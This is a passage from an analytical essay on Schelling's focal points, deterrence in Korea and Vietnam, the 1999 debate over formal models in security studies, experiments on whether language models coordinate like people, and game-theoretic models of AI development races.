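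A later experiment separated two possible reasons for this: unequal payoffs and conflict over which outcome to choose. In the "pizza night" game, one spouse loves pizza and the other does not, and they must meet at one of two pizza restaurants without consulting each other. The same spouse enjoys the evening more at either restaurant, so they have no reason to disagree about the place. Isoni and colleagues report that players coordinated more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one player earned 17 and the other 4. Conflict was the main obstacle, although inequality also reduced coordination to some extent. Two states may thus find it easier to settle on a conspicuous limit when every possible limit favours the same state than when each state does better under a different limit.

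Players who could not see the payoffs, and so were unsure whether their interests conflicted, followed the nearness rule less often than players who knew they conflicted. Teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff difference was small. The team result is encouraging for Schelling's account, because committees make many of the decisions he wrote about.

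Schelling expected the same cues to work when rivals can talk, at least if they face a deadline. At the last moment there is no time for another message, so each side must again guess what the other will do. Isoni and his co-authors tested this in 2014 by letting players see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds. The players cared most about claiming all the available money, and then about dividing it as equally as possible. Position on the board mattered only when an equal split was impossible, when it influenced who got the larger share. In one such layout, according to the American Economic Association, the favoured player earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches. In many other pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before time ran out.

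Equality can be a focal point, but people may also choose it because they think it fair, and it can mean more than one thing. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, two players divided 100 points, with each point giving a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. If the first player's prize is $20 and the second's is $5, for example, an equal division of points is 50 each, while equal expected winnings require 20 points for the first player and 80 for the second. Players who knew only their own prize tended to settle on 50 each. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised expected winnings instead.

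Some players also compromise between focal points. Mehta and her co-authors dealt cards to pairs who could earn £10 by pooling four aces. Of the players who held three of the aces, 52 per cent asked for £5, an equal share, and 12 per cent asked for £7.50, a share in proportion to their aces. Another 24 per cent asked for £6, which lies between the two.

An announcement can be more effective than any of these cues. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, pairs reached one player's preferred outcome in 19 per cent of games without communication. When that player alone could send a non-binding message about what she intended to do, the figure was 96 per cent.

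For rivals whose interests conflict, these results support a narrower claim than Schelling's. A conspicuous line can help them choose between limits that they value almost equally, but it is unlikely to overcome a strong preference for different limits. The players in the experiments were mostly strangers who played once for small sums of money. Governments deal with each other for decades and can build on precedent, which Schelling also counted as a source of focal points. The experiments provide little evidence about how much that helps.

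### Do AI agents share human focal points?

Companies increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as agents that act alongside people and other models. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 of these models. Each model answered each of the 28 questions 90 times, with the options in different orders. For the coordination task, the researchers told each model that its partner was another language model. The table compares human scores with those of two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A score of 1 again represents chance.

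| | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, coordinating | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Most of the models' agreement reflects how similar they are, and only a little comes from anticipating a partner. They appear to coordinate about as well as people or better, but they already agreed with one another when nobody had asked them to. On the Nottingham questions, trying to coordinate raised the human score by 0.98, the Llama score by 0.29 and the Qwen score by 0.15. Similarity also helps less across developers. People clearly outperformed a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models on the same questions.

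The models also differed from people in which options they treated as salient. People trying to match one another's choice from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. When the researchers told the models to look for the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, so they matched one another very well but not most people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people often chose 2000.

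Using more computation for reasoning did not help. An OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning produced longer, more elaborate justifications but often still chose the first option. Telling the models to think as someone from Nottingham raised their scores to the human level or above. With this prompt, they chose Saturday night, the popular human answer, in nearly every run of a question about times of the week.

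Aharon and colleagues also tested a version of the disc game in which interests conflict. Two players assign every disc to one side or the other, and each loses 20 per cent of a disc's value if they disagree about it. The larger of two OpenAI models, playing against students' recorded choices, behaved much like a strategy that assigns each disc to the nearer player. The humans earned 32 points on average with this model and 19 with the smaller one, while both models earned about 28.5. When the researchers told the larger model to maximise its own payoff, it earned slightly less.

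So the larger model handled a conflict of interest well, but it was playing against choices students had already made and had nothing real to gain or lose. The study mostly covers models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ. Its clearest lesson fits Schelling's view that focal points depend on what particular players know about one another. An analyst who has found a focal point among people cannot assume that AI agents will choose it, or that agents from different developers will choose the same one.

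### Limits in Korea and the nuclear line

Schelling cared about these games because he thought governments played them in war. He used the Korean War (1950 to 1953) to illustrate tacit bargaining, in which opponents settle on mutual limits through their actions and expectations, without an enforceable agreement. The United States used no nuclear weapons and kept its bombing campaign out of China, while American bases in Japan escaped air attack. These limits followed sharp distinctions that both sides could recognise, as one would expect from his theory.

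Schelling published his essay on bargaining and limited war in 1957, four years after the Korean armistice, so he was describing limits that he already knew had held. An analyst in early 1950 would probably have named the 38th parallel, the border between North and South, as the most conspicuous line in Korea. North Korean forces crossed it that June, and United Nations forces crossed it northward in October. The idea of a focal point explains why a limit tends to lie on a conspicuous line, but it does not identify which of several such lines will hold. Fear of a wider war could also have produced this restraint.

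A model of war as bargaining also does not predict which issues the parties will refuse to bargain over. An essay on Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine points out that both sides in the armistice talks treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable, even while they accepted limits on the fighting.

The record on nuclear weapons is more favourable to Schelling. No state has used one in war since 1945, and he made this the subject of his Nobel lecture in 2005. According to Field, he had already stressed the value of a bright line between nuclear and conventional weapons in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. Enemies can recognise the rule "no nuclear weapons" without discussion, but under "only small ones" they could disagree about what counts as small. Schelling therefore made the argument before most of the record that supports it, though arguing that a line is valuable is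 a weaker claim than forecasting that governments will respect it for decades.

Field contrasts Schelling with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who did make a forecast. Von Neumann regarded the nuclear standoff as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and concluded that the United States should attack immediately. Field takes the peace that followed as evidence that formal theory that assumes rational, self-interested players does little to help us understand deterrence.

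This conclusion is too broad, because von Neumann's result depends on the payoffs he assumed. With the stag hunt payoffs of Schelling's surprise-attack model, peace is also an equilibrium. In Intriligator and Brito's model, two large arsenals deter each other even though both governments act on calculation. Field reasonably replies that deterrence works only because each side doubts that the other is wholly rational and self-regarding. A purely self-interested government would gain nothing by retaliating after its country had been destroyed, so an enemy sure it faced such a government could attack without fearing retaliation. The dispute is then about what motivates leaders, which mathematics cannot settle.

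Peace was also less certain than it looks in retrospect. Field writes that in 1953 Eisenhower rejected a committee's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with global nuclear war unless it came to terms within two years. In 1954 a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group recommended that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war. Kennedy seriously considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. A few different decisions might have made von Neumann look right, and researchers have only this one case to study.

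Fear of retaliation, moral revulsion, luck and a shared sense of a line that nobody should cross could each explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons help a little to distinguish between these explanations. For example, American restraint in Vietnam is harder to explain by fear of retaliation alone, although North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies.

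Schelling got more direct evidence in September 1961, when he ran war games at Camp David with senior American officials and strategists, including McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. The players were strikingly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even on a small scale. But Americans played both sides, so the games provided no evidence about whether Soviet leaders shared this reluctance.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

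The main alleged failure of Schelling's ideas is Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam that began in 1965. The United States raised the pressure in stages, hoping Hanoi would give way to avoid worse. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) similarly argues that the power to hurt is most useful when held in reserve, because the threat of further harm gives the enemy a reason to concede. The campaign continued until 1968 and did not make Hanoi abandon its aims.

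Writers disagree about how far Schelling was responsible for the bombing. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes him as an adviser on the war to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. It presumes that his theories shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing, but acknowledges that the full extent of his involvement is unclear. The journalist Fred Kaplan linked Schelling to the campaign in a 1983 book and a 2005 article, but Schelling's biographer Robert Dodge vigorously challenged Kaplan's account. Schelling later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. He stopped advising the government in 1970 to protest the war's expansion into Cambodia.

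The dates do not settle whether Schelling influenced the bombing campaign. *Arms and Influence* appeared a year after the bombing began, but Schelling had published his main essays on bargaining in 1956 and 1957, and he knew McNaughton. The campaign's resemblance to his theory is weak evidence of influence, because a government afraid of drawing China into the war already had reason to escalate slowly.

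The campaign's failure is evidence about the idea, whoever inspired the campaign. Schelling thought coercion could succeed only if both sides had room to negotiate and the threatened harm outweighed the benefit of holding out. The threat and the promise of relief also had to be credible, and the enemy needed a clear and adequate period in which to comply. A defender can argue that Rolling Thunder did not meet these conditions, much as defenders of Richardson's equations can blame a poor result on the choice of data. Schelling's theory is in one respect harder to test than the equations, because he gave no way to measure how much harm would be enough. An observer can tell only by seeing whether the enemy concedes.

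Schelling later said of the Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South, that "they weren't rational". If a theorist can explain any failure this way, no failure counts against the theory. A less convenient explanation is that Hanoi's leaders were rational and wanted to unite the country more than to stop the bombing. The theory allows for such an enemy, but an adviser would have needed a reliable estimate of Hanoi's resolve before the bombing began, and no one had one.

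### Were the examples chosen to fit?

In the 1970s and 1980s, political scientists including Alexander George, Richard Smoke and Richard Ned Lebow used detailed histories of crises to challenge rational deterrence theory, the idea that a state refrains from attacking when it expects an attack to leave it worse off. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal 1989) defends the theory but also states the critics' complaint about Schelling. *Arms and Influence* is full of examples from many centuries, but almost any event can be described in hindsight as the result of sensible calculation. An intensive study of one case can show that such an account is false, and Schelling did not attempt one.

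In an interview with the American Economic Association, Sugden raised the possibility that a tacit agreement to give way in each other's sphere of influence explains why the United States did not act when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and why the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. This is plausible, but the United States might have stayed out of Hungary simply because intervention was too dangerous. We cannot tell which explanation is right from two events that an expert selected decades later.

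Achen and Snidal's best reply was that the critics had a selection problem of their own. Suppose that deterrence prevents 80 out of 100 planned attacks. The 80 prevented attacks may leave little trace, while the other 20 become famous crises. A historian who studies only those crises will conclude that deterrence always fails. Experts can also classify the same crisis differently. One researcher counted the 1958 confrontation over the island of Quemoy, off the Chinese coast, as a deterrence success. George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not consider it acute enough.

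Achen and Snidal concluded that case studies are essential for developing theories but cannot test them. They also argued that rational choice theory concerns what leaders do, so evidence that leaders did not consciously calculate does not refute it. These arguments are a good defence against the critics' histories, but they do not support Schelling's examples. If a carefully researched case study cannot test the theory, neither can a paragraph about gangsters or ancient generals. Schelling's examples can still suggest what to look for, but the case for using focal points to make predictions has to rest mainly on experiments, in which focal points have less influence as the players' interests diverge.

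## What does mathematics add to a strategic argument?

Neither Richardson's equations nor Schelling's focal points have proved reliable guides to what rivals with opposed interests will do. Mathematics might still improve a strategic argument in other ways, such as by exposing its mistakes. Political scientists argued about this in *International Security* in 1999, after Walt criticised what he called the "second wave" of formal work on war and military force. He complained that the second-wave theorists had largely ignored Schelling's warning against treating strategy as a branch of mathematics. He argued that their models had become more technical without a matching gain in insight.

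### Walt's case against the second wave

Walt wanted a theory to be precise, logically consistent, original, and supported by evidence. He credited formal work with precision and consistency but valued originality and evidence more, because a roughly accurate theory can be very useful, whereas a consistent but false one cannot. Darwin's theory of natural selection was a major achievement even though he could not fully explain how parents pass on favourable traits.

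A consistent argument can still reach a false conclusion if its premises are wrong. Many models assume that people follow Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Experiments have found that people do not revise their beliefs this way, so a modeller can reason correctly from the rule and still make a false prediction.

Walt thought much of the second wave's work was unoriginal. In 1989 James Morrow published an elaborate model of crisis bargaining. Its main result was that crises and wars require some form of uncertainty, which other scholars had already proposed. Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare built a three-stage model of deterrence in 1991 and recommended nuclear forces that could survive an attack, as strategists had for decades. In Walt's view they had "reinvented the central elements of deterrence theory without improving on it". The two models' results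 also conflicted, since Kilgour and Zagare found that deterrence could fail without any misperception. Walt concluded that modellers can build a model to produce any conclusion they want.

Walt's most detailed criticism concerned evidence. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman modelled a dispute between two states with eight possible outcomes and tested the model on 707 observations of pairs of European states between 1815 and 1970. In most of their tests, they checked only whether one particular outcome had occurred when the model predicted it. In the test of whether state B gives way, for example, the model predicted some other outcome in 442 cases where some other outcome occurred. Walt objected that these cases counted as successes even if the model had predicted negotiation and the result was war.

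Walt also criticised the case studies in Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's book. They argued that a democracy may strike first because it fears that a dictatorship will exploit its reluctance to fight. Their example was Turkey, a democracy that did not use force against Greece over Cyprus in 1967 but occupied part of the island in 1974. However, Greece was under military rule in both crises. They replied that the Greek dictatorship had faced domestic constraints more typical of a democracy, and Walt called such flexible coding the antithesis of rigour.

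Walt had more praise for *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, but rejected its main mechanism. If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources, the two larger ones could join forces and absorb the smallest. In the model, the smallest can save itself by giving 10 to the strongest, which makes the shares 50, 35 and 15. The middle state must then protect the smallest, because any further gain would let the strongest absorb them both. Walt pointed out that real states are notoriously unwilling to hand resources to powerful rivals. When Niou, Ordeshook and Rose tested the model on European alliances between 1870 and 1914, they had to rule out a Franco-German alliance because of the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, a factor the model did not include.

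### The replies

All the replies defended mathematics as a way to find faults that are hard to see in verbal arguments. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow argue in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* that consistency has to come before originality and evidence. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so no evidence can count against a theory that contains one. Their example is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*, perhaps the most influential book in the field at the time. Waltz wrote that states face a prisoner's dilemma, but also that politics among the European great powers tended towards a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Rivals can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating. A sympathetic reader could suppose that Waltz meant different periods, but readers could still draw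 opposite conclusions from the book about whether rivals can cooperate.

Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, likewise faulted Walt for seeming to accept inconsistency, and called formal models "the strongest possible protection against improper argumentation". The protection works partly because others can check the steps. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow admitted that they and a co-author had published a surprising equilibrium that turned out to be a mathematical error. Because they had stated every assumption, the error was easy to find and nobody disputed it.

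The disagreement over consistency was narrower than it sounded. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow thought that scholars should repair an inconsistent theory rather than abandon it, and that many of Walt's examples of fruitful but inconsistent theories were vague or incomplete rather than inconsistent. Walt accepted that mathematics helps with the repairs.

In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell compared formalisation to an accounting standard, which lets insiders and outsiders see how a firm is doing. He illustrated this with one of Walt's criticisms. Powell had published a model in which states cooperate if fighting is costly enough. Walt called this an old idea under a new name, because scholars had long argued that states cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage over attack.

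Powell answered with a few lines of algebra. Let p be a state's chance of winning if it attacks, q its chance if it is attacked, and c the cost of fighting. If victory is worth 1 and defeat 0 before costs, attacking is worth p − c and being attacked is worth q − c. The advantage of attacking over being attacked is therefore p − q, which does not depend on the cost of fighting.

For example, suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.5 and a peaceful settlement is worth 0.4. If fighting costs 0.1, attacking is worth 0.5 and the state prefers war. If fighting costs 0.3, attacking is worth 0.3 and the state settles. The advantage of striking first is 0.1 in both cases, so the change in cost alone determines whether the state attacks. Powell allowed that the offensive advantage could be defined to include the cost, but Walt had not said which definition he was using.

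Powell conceded that formal theory has no special power to generate ideas, but argued that modellers can contribute something original by working out what an idea implies, wherever it came from. James Fearon, for example, distinguished between signs of resolve that a challenger can see before a crisis, such as an alliance, and those that appear only during it. An alliance discourages most challengers, so those who make a threat anyway tend to be unusually determined. Alliances should therefore prevent many crises but be associated with failed deterrence in the crises that still occur. Powell reported that this explanation fitted the data better than older ones based on the balance of power or of interests.

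Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cited a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, who found that leaders can benefit from surrounding themselves with "yes-men". A leader will attribute a critic's objection to bias, but will take one seriously from an adviser who nearly always agrees. This finding contradicts the usual advice to consult people with diverse opinions, so it is hard to dismiss as a mathematical restatement of the obvious.

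The replies were weakest on evidence. In the four journals Walt surveyed, 35 of the 89 formal articles published between 1989 and 1998 contained systematic evidence. Walt took this as a sign that testing was not central to formal work, and Powell took it as a sign of the opposite. The figure means little without a comparable one for informal articles, which neither gave. Powell observed that two of the most influential informal works, Waltz's book and Jervis's 1978 paper, contained no systematic tests.

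In *Return of the Luddites*, Niou and Ordeshook (1999) conceded more than the others. They agreed that formal work on security rarely begins with a well-documented fact that needs explaining, that some formalism exists for its own sake, and that researchers rarely test competing models against each other. But they thought the alternative to formal work was worse. The Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?* quotes their description of political science as "mired in imprecision, vagueness, obscure logic".

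### Brinkmanship in words and in algebra

Powell formalised one of Schelling's best-known arguments, so we can see what the mathematics changed. Schelling asked how a state could use nuclear weapons to pressure a rival that could destroy it in return, since a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe. He answered that a state can instead take steps that raise the chance of a war nobody wants, such as sending warships to confront the other side's. He compared the brink to a steepening slope on which two climbers are roped together. One can frighten the other by moving further down, because either might slip and drag both over. A crisis is then a competition in risk-taking that continues until one side finds the shared danger too great.

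In Powell's model of a nuclear crisis, the state with greater resolve may lose. Walt credits Powell with proving that the usual premises do not imply that the side willing to run the greater risk will win, which was a widely accepted view.

A game with invented numbers, far simpler than Powell's, shows how this can happen. State B can demand a territory that state A holds. The territory is worth 1 to the state that ends up with it. If B makes the demand, A can concede or take a step that creates a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. If A takes the step and war does not break out, B can back down or take a similar step. If B takes that step and there is still no war, B gets the territory.

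A state's resolve is the greatest risk of war it would accept to be sure of getting the territory if war is avoided. If a state would lose L in a war, running a risk r is worth (1 − r) − rL, which is zero when r = 1/(1 + L). A would lose 4, so its resolve is 20 per cent. B may be timid, with a loss of 19 and a resolve of 5 per cent, or bold, with a loss of 1 and a resolve of 50 per cent. A timid B never takes the second step, because it is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, while a bold B always does, because it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

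If A knows whether B is timid or bold, the more resolute state wins without any risk of war. A would concede to a bold B but resist a timid one, so a timid B makes no demand.

Now suppose A cannot tell, and believes that B is timid with probability p. A's own step costs it 0.4 on average. If the crisis continues, A keeps the territory when B is timid and loses another 0.4 on average when B is bold. Resisting is therefore worth

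−0.4 + 0.9[p − 0.4(1 − p)] = 1.26p − 0.76

Conceding is worth 0, so A resists only if p is above about 0.6. The table gives the equilibrium outcomes for different beliefs.

| What A believes about B | Who gets the territory | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly timid | A | 0 |
| Certainly bold | B | 0 |
| 50 per cent likely to be timid | B, whether timid or bold | 0 |
| 80 per cent likely to be timid | Sometimes A, sometimes B | 2.4 per cent |

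When p is 0.5, A concedes to every demand, so even a timid B demands the territory and gets it. A has four times the resolve of a timid B but loses because it cannot tell that B is timid. When p is 0.8, A cannot always concede, because a timid B would then always make the demand and A would do better to resist. It cannot always resist either, because then only a bold B would make the demand and A would do better to concede. In equilibrium, a timid B makes the demand 38 per cent of the time, and A resists 34 per cent of the demands it receives.

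The model keeps Schelling's central idea, since both states use the risk of a war that neither would start deliberately. But the conclusion about resolve now holds only if each side knows how resolute the other is. The algebra also produces new results. A can calculate how confident it must be before it resists, and all the risk of war in this game comes from A's uncertainty about B. The risk is higher when A is fairly confident that B is timid than when A thinks the odds are even, which would be hard to guess from the story of the climbers.

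The result about resolve is easy to explain without mathematics once someone has found it. Poker players know that someone with a strong hand sometimes folds to a bluff. Powell agreed that anyone can in principle put a formal argument into ordinary language, but he thought the translation would in practice be long and hard to work with.

Powell found a larger gap in Schelling's argument about the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, a spiralling fear that Schelling had also modelled mathematically. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report that Powell showed the argument holds only if neither side can end the crisis by giving up what they are quarrelling over, an assumption Schelling had not stated. If either side can, nuclear war can occur only by accident.

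Suppose a government loses 1 by giving up the stakes, 50 by striking first, and 60 by being struck first. If it is sure an attack is coming, it loses 10 less by striking first than by waiting, but 59 less by conceding. The advantage of striking first therefore does not by itself give the government a reason to strike. This holds only if the rival accepts the concession in time. A government that doubts this is back in the situation Schelling described, where fear of being attacked can be a reason to attack.

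This case supports the claim that mathematics exposes hidden assumptions, with the qualification that someone still has to look for them. Writing an argument as a model makes an omission easier to find. Schelling's 1960 payoff table gave each side two choices, to attack or to hold back, so any reader could have noticed that conceding was missing, but Powell did not publish his analysis until 1989.

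### Schelling's influence on the mathematicians

Powell corrected Schelling with methods that Schelling had helped inspire. According to Myerson, most game theorists in the 1950s described a game only by what each group of players could guarantee itself by acting together. This approach leaves out who moves first, what each player knows and whether anyone will believe a threat. Schelling's bargaining examples depended on those details, and none of them used the standard approach.

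John Nash had published his idea of equilibrium by 1951, but it became the main tool of game theory only after Harsanyi, Selten and others extended it in the 1960s and 1970s. Myerson credits Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* with prompting Harsanyi and Selten to start this work a decade after Nash. Harsanyi first showed interest in this kind of theory in print in a 1961 footnote responding to Schelling's criticism. In 1964 Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people bind themselves to threats and promises, which the standard approach had assumed away.

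Harsanyi went on to develop a theory of games, like the brinkmanship game above, in which players lack information about one another. Selten, and later David Kreps and Robert Wilson, worked out equilibria for games in which players move in sequence. Footnotes and acknowledgements are good evidence of influence, although Harsanyi and Selten might have reached the same ideas without Schelling. Myerson also wrote his paper for a conference in Schelling's honour, which may have made him more generous in crediting Schelling.

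Later theory made Schelling's ideas about commitment more exact. A player makes a commitment by visibly binding its own later choice in order to change what others expect and do. Schelling argued that a player can sometimes commit to a promise by staking its relationship with the other player on it. Myerson uses a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt to work out when this succeeds.

Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma twice, and one promises to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first. The promise is not credible, because the player who made it will do better in the last round by being aggressive. If the second round is the stag hunt instead, the players can expect friendliness in that round if both were friendly in the first, and aggression otherwise. Both expectations are credible because mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria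 of the stag hunt. A player who is aggressive in the first round then gains 20 in that round (50 instead of 30) but loses 30 in the second (20 instead of 50).

Friendliness pays if a player values a point in the second round at least two-thirds as much as a point in the first. The poor equilibrium that trapped the inhabitants of Myerson's second island helps here, because it makes the threat believable. Schelling explains in words why reputation matters, and the calculation shows how much players must care about the future for reputation to keep them friendly.

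### Comparing the two records

The two traditions borrowed so much from each other that it is hard to credit a success to only one of them. The participants in the 1999 dispute also chose their own evidence. Walt discussed eleven formal works, picking prominent ones so that any bias would favour the modellers. Powell responded by pointing out weaknesses in well-known informal works. He admitted that both articles exemplified "the worst in research design" and that no social scientist would accept either verdict on such evidence.

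A fair sample of ideas from both traditions would be hard to collect, because people remember informal ideas mainly when they succeed. Suppose each tradition produces 200 ideas, of which 10 prove valuable. If a critic compares the 10 remembered informal ideas with all 200 published models, informal ideas will seem never to fail and formal models will seem to fail 95 per cent of the time. Focal points and commitment are remembered from a period that also produced many verbal arguments about strategy that nobody now reads.

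The two kinds of claim also differ in how easily evidence can refute them. Richardson's equations specified a definite relationship between two countries' arms, so economists could show that they fitted military spending badly. Nobody can run a similar test on the claim that a crisis is a competition in taking risks. An analyst can say that one side had less resolve if it gives way, that the risk was real if war breaks out, and that both sides were prudent if there is no crisis. Powell complained that scholars could "explain" almost any outcome after the fact in a way that fitted existing theories. Judging the two approaches only by how often they have been refuted therefore favours the vaguer one.

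Formalising a strategic claim can make it easier to test, as happened with another of Schelling's ideas. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggested that leaders bargain more strongly if they would be punished at home for backing down, and that democracies and other states might differ in this respect. Fearon modelled the idea in 1994 and derived the prediction that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Because the prediction was definite, Walt could list apparent exceptions, such as American concessions to North Korea after it seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968. A 1996 statistical study by Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart supported some of Fearon's predictions.

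However, mathematics does not guarantee that a claim is testable. *War and Reason* was fully formal, yet it kept its explanation of the Cyprus crises by reclassifying a dictatorship. Many models also depend on quantities that nobody can observe, such as resolve. The brinkmanship game above could equally describe two firms in a price war, with bankruptcy in place of nuclear war. The algebra does not determine which real contests the game fits, so deciding that takes judgement as informal as any of Schelling's analogies.

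Some modellers conclude that models are best used to tell disciplined stories and should not be judged by their predictions. The modeller has to state who the characters are and what they want, know and can do, and the ending must follow from these premises. Readers can then dispute a particular premise instead of arguing about what the modeller meant. On this view, the brinkmanship game is valuable because it shows how a resolute state can lose to a timid one, and it does not matter that the numbers are invented.

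Powell agreed that models discipline thought but wanted that discipline to lead to tests. The idea that models are stories fits much of what game theorists do, and it brings them closer to Schelling, whose example of the roped climbers is also a story. But a story's conclusion can follow from its premises and still mislead a government whose situation doesn't match those premises, so a modeller who offers the story as policy advice still needs the evidence that Walt asked for.

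## What have formal models of AI races shown?

Formal models of AI races support conflicting policies, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions. Depending on the model, rivals should hide their progress or reveal it, and a pause is either hopeless or in each side's own interest.

### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later papers extend or respond to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

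A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, for an expected payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The laggard therefore undercuts the leader whenever s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > D/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

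With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. A leader who chose 0.6 in that case would lose, because the laggard's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying out and almost 0.4 from undercutting the leader on safety. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

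Information has a less obvious effect. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ more in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a two-team race.

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
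|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know each other's capabilities can create more danger than teams that know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ². Teams that know both capabilities take large risks whenever the two are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ.

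The last row of the table is an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also noted. When both capabilities are known, halving enmity, e, doubles the leader's safety level until that level reaches 1. When each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is x/(1 + e), which rises by only a third when e falls from 1 to 0.5.

The resulting advice is to reduce enmity, for example through joint projects, and to reduce the number of teams. Secrecy about capabilities can also help when enmity is high, but Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements depend on.

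### When the better team can lose

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 in score wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, this model converges to the 2013 model.

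Races are usually safer when they are less decisive, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then helps less. Luck can also reverse the advice about secrecy. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. In a highly decisive race, the danger from close rivals cutting corners can outweigh the benefit of distant rivals competing less, so secrecy can be safer. In a less decisive race, close rivals who know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so openness is safer.

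In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the order changes when m is 6. The difference in danger is small, because for those values the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with or without openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its caution slows only itself but makes both states safer. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both states choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level was already the maximum.

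The historical evidence for the model is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues give four examples, one for each combination of open or secret capabilities and a large or small gap. For a secret race with a large gap, they use the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. The United States wrongly believed that it was far behind, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In this case a state did race because of a false belief, but the result was a larger arsenal, not the technological accident that is the danger in the model. The modellers also chose the examples themselves, so, like many of Schelling's, they can illustrate a theory but hardly test it.

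### Racing and pacing

Both models allow each side a single choice, but AI companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analysed this possibility in September, the month several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year adds one unit of capability.

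Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, where 0 < g < 1. The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. Once the more capable firm exceeds it, both firms face a hazard, λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing in this model means developing along the threshold at speed g, which keeps the hazard at zero.

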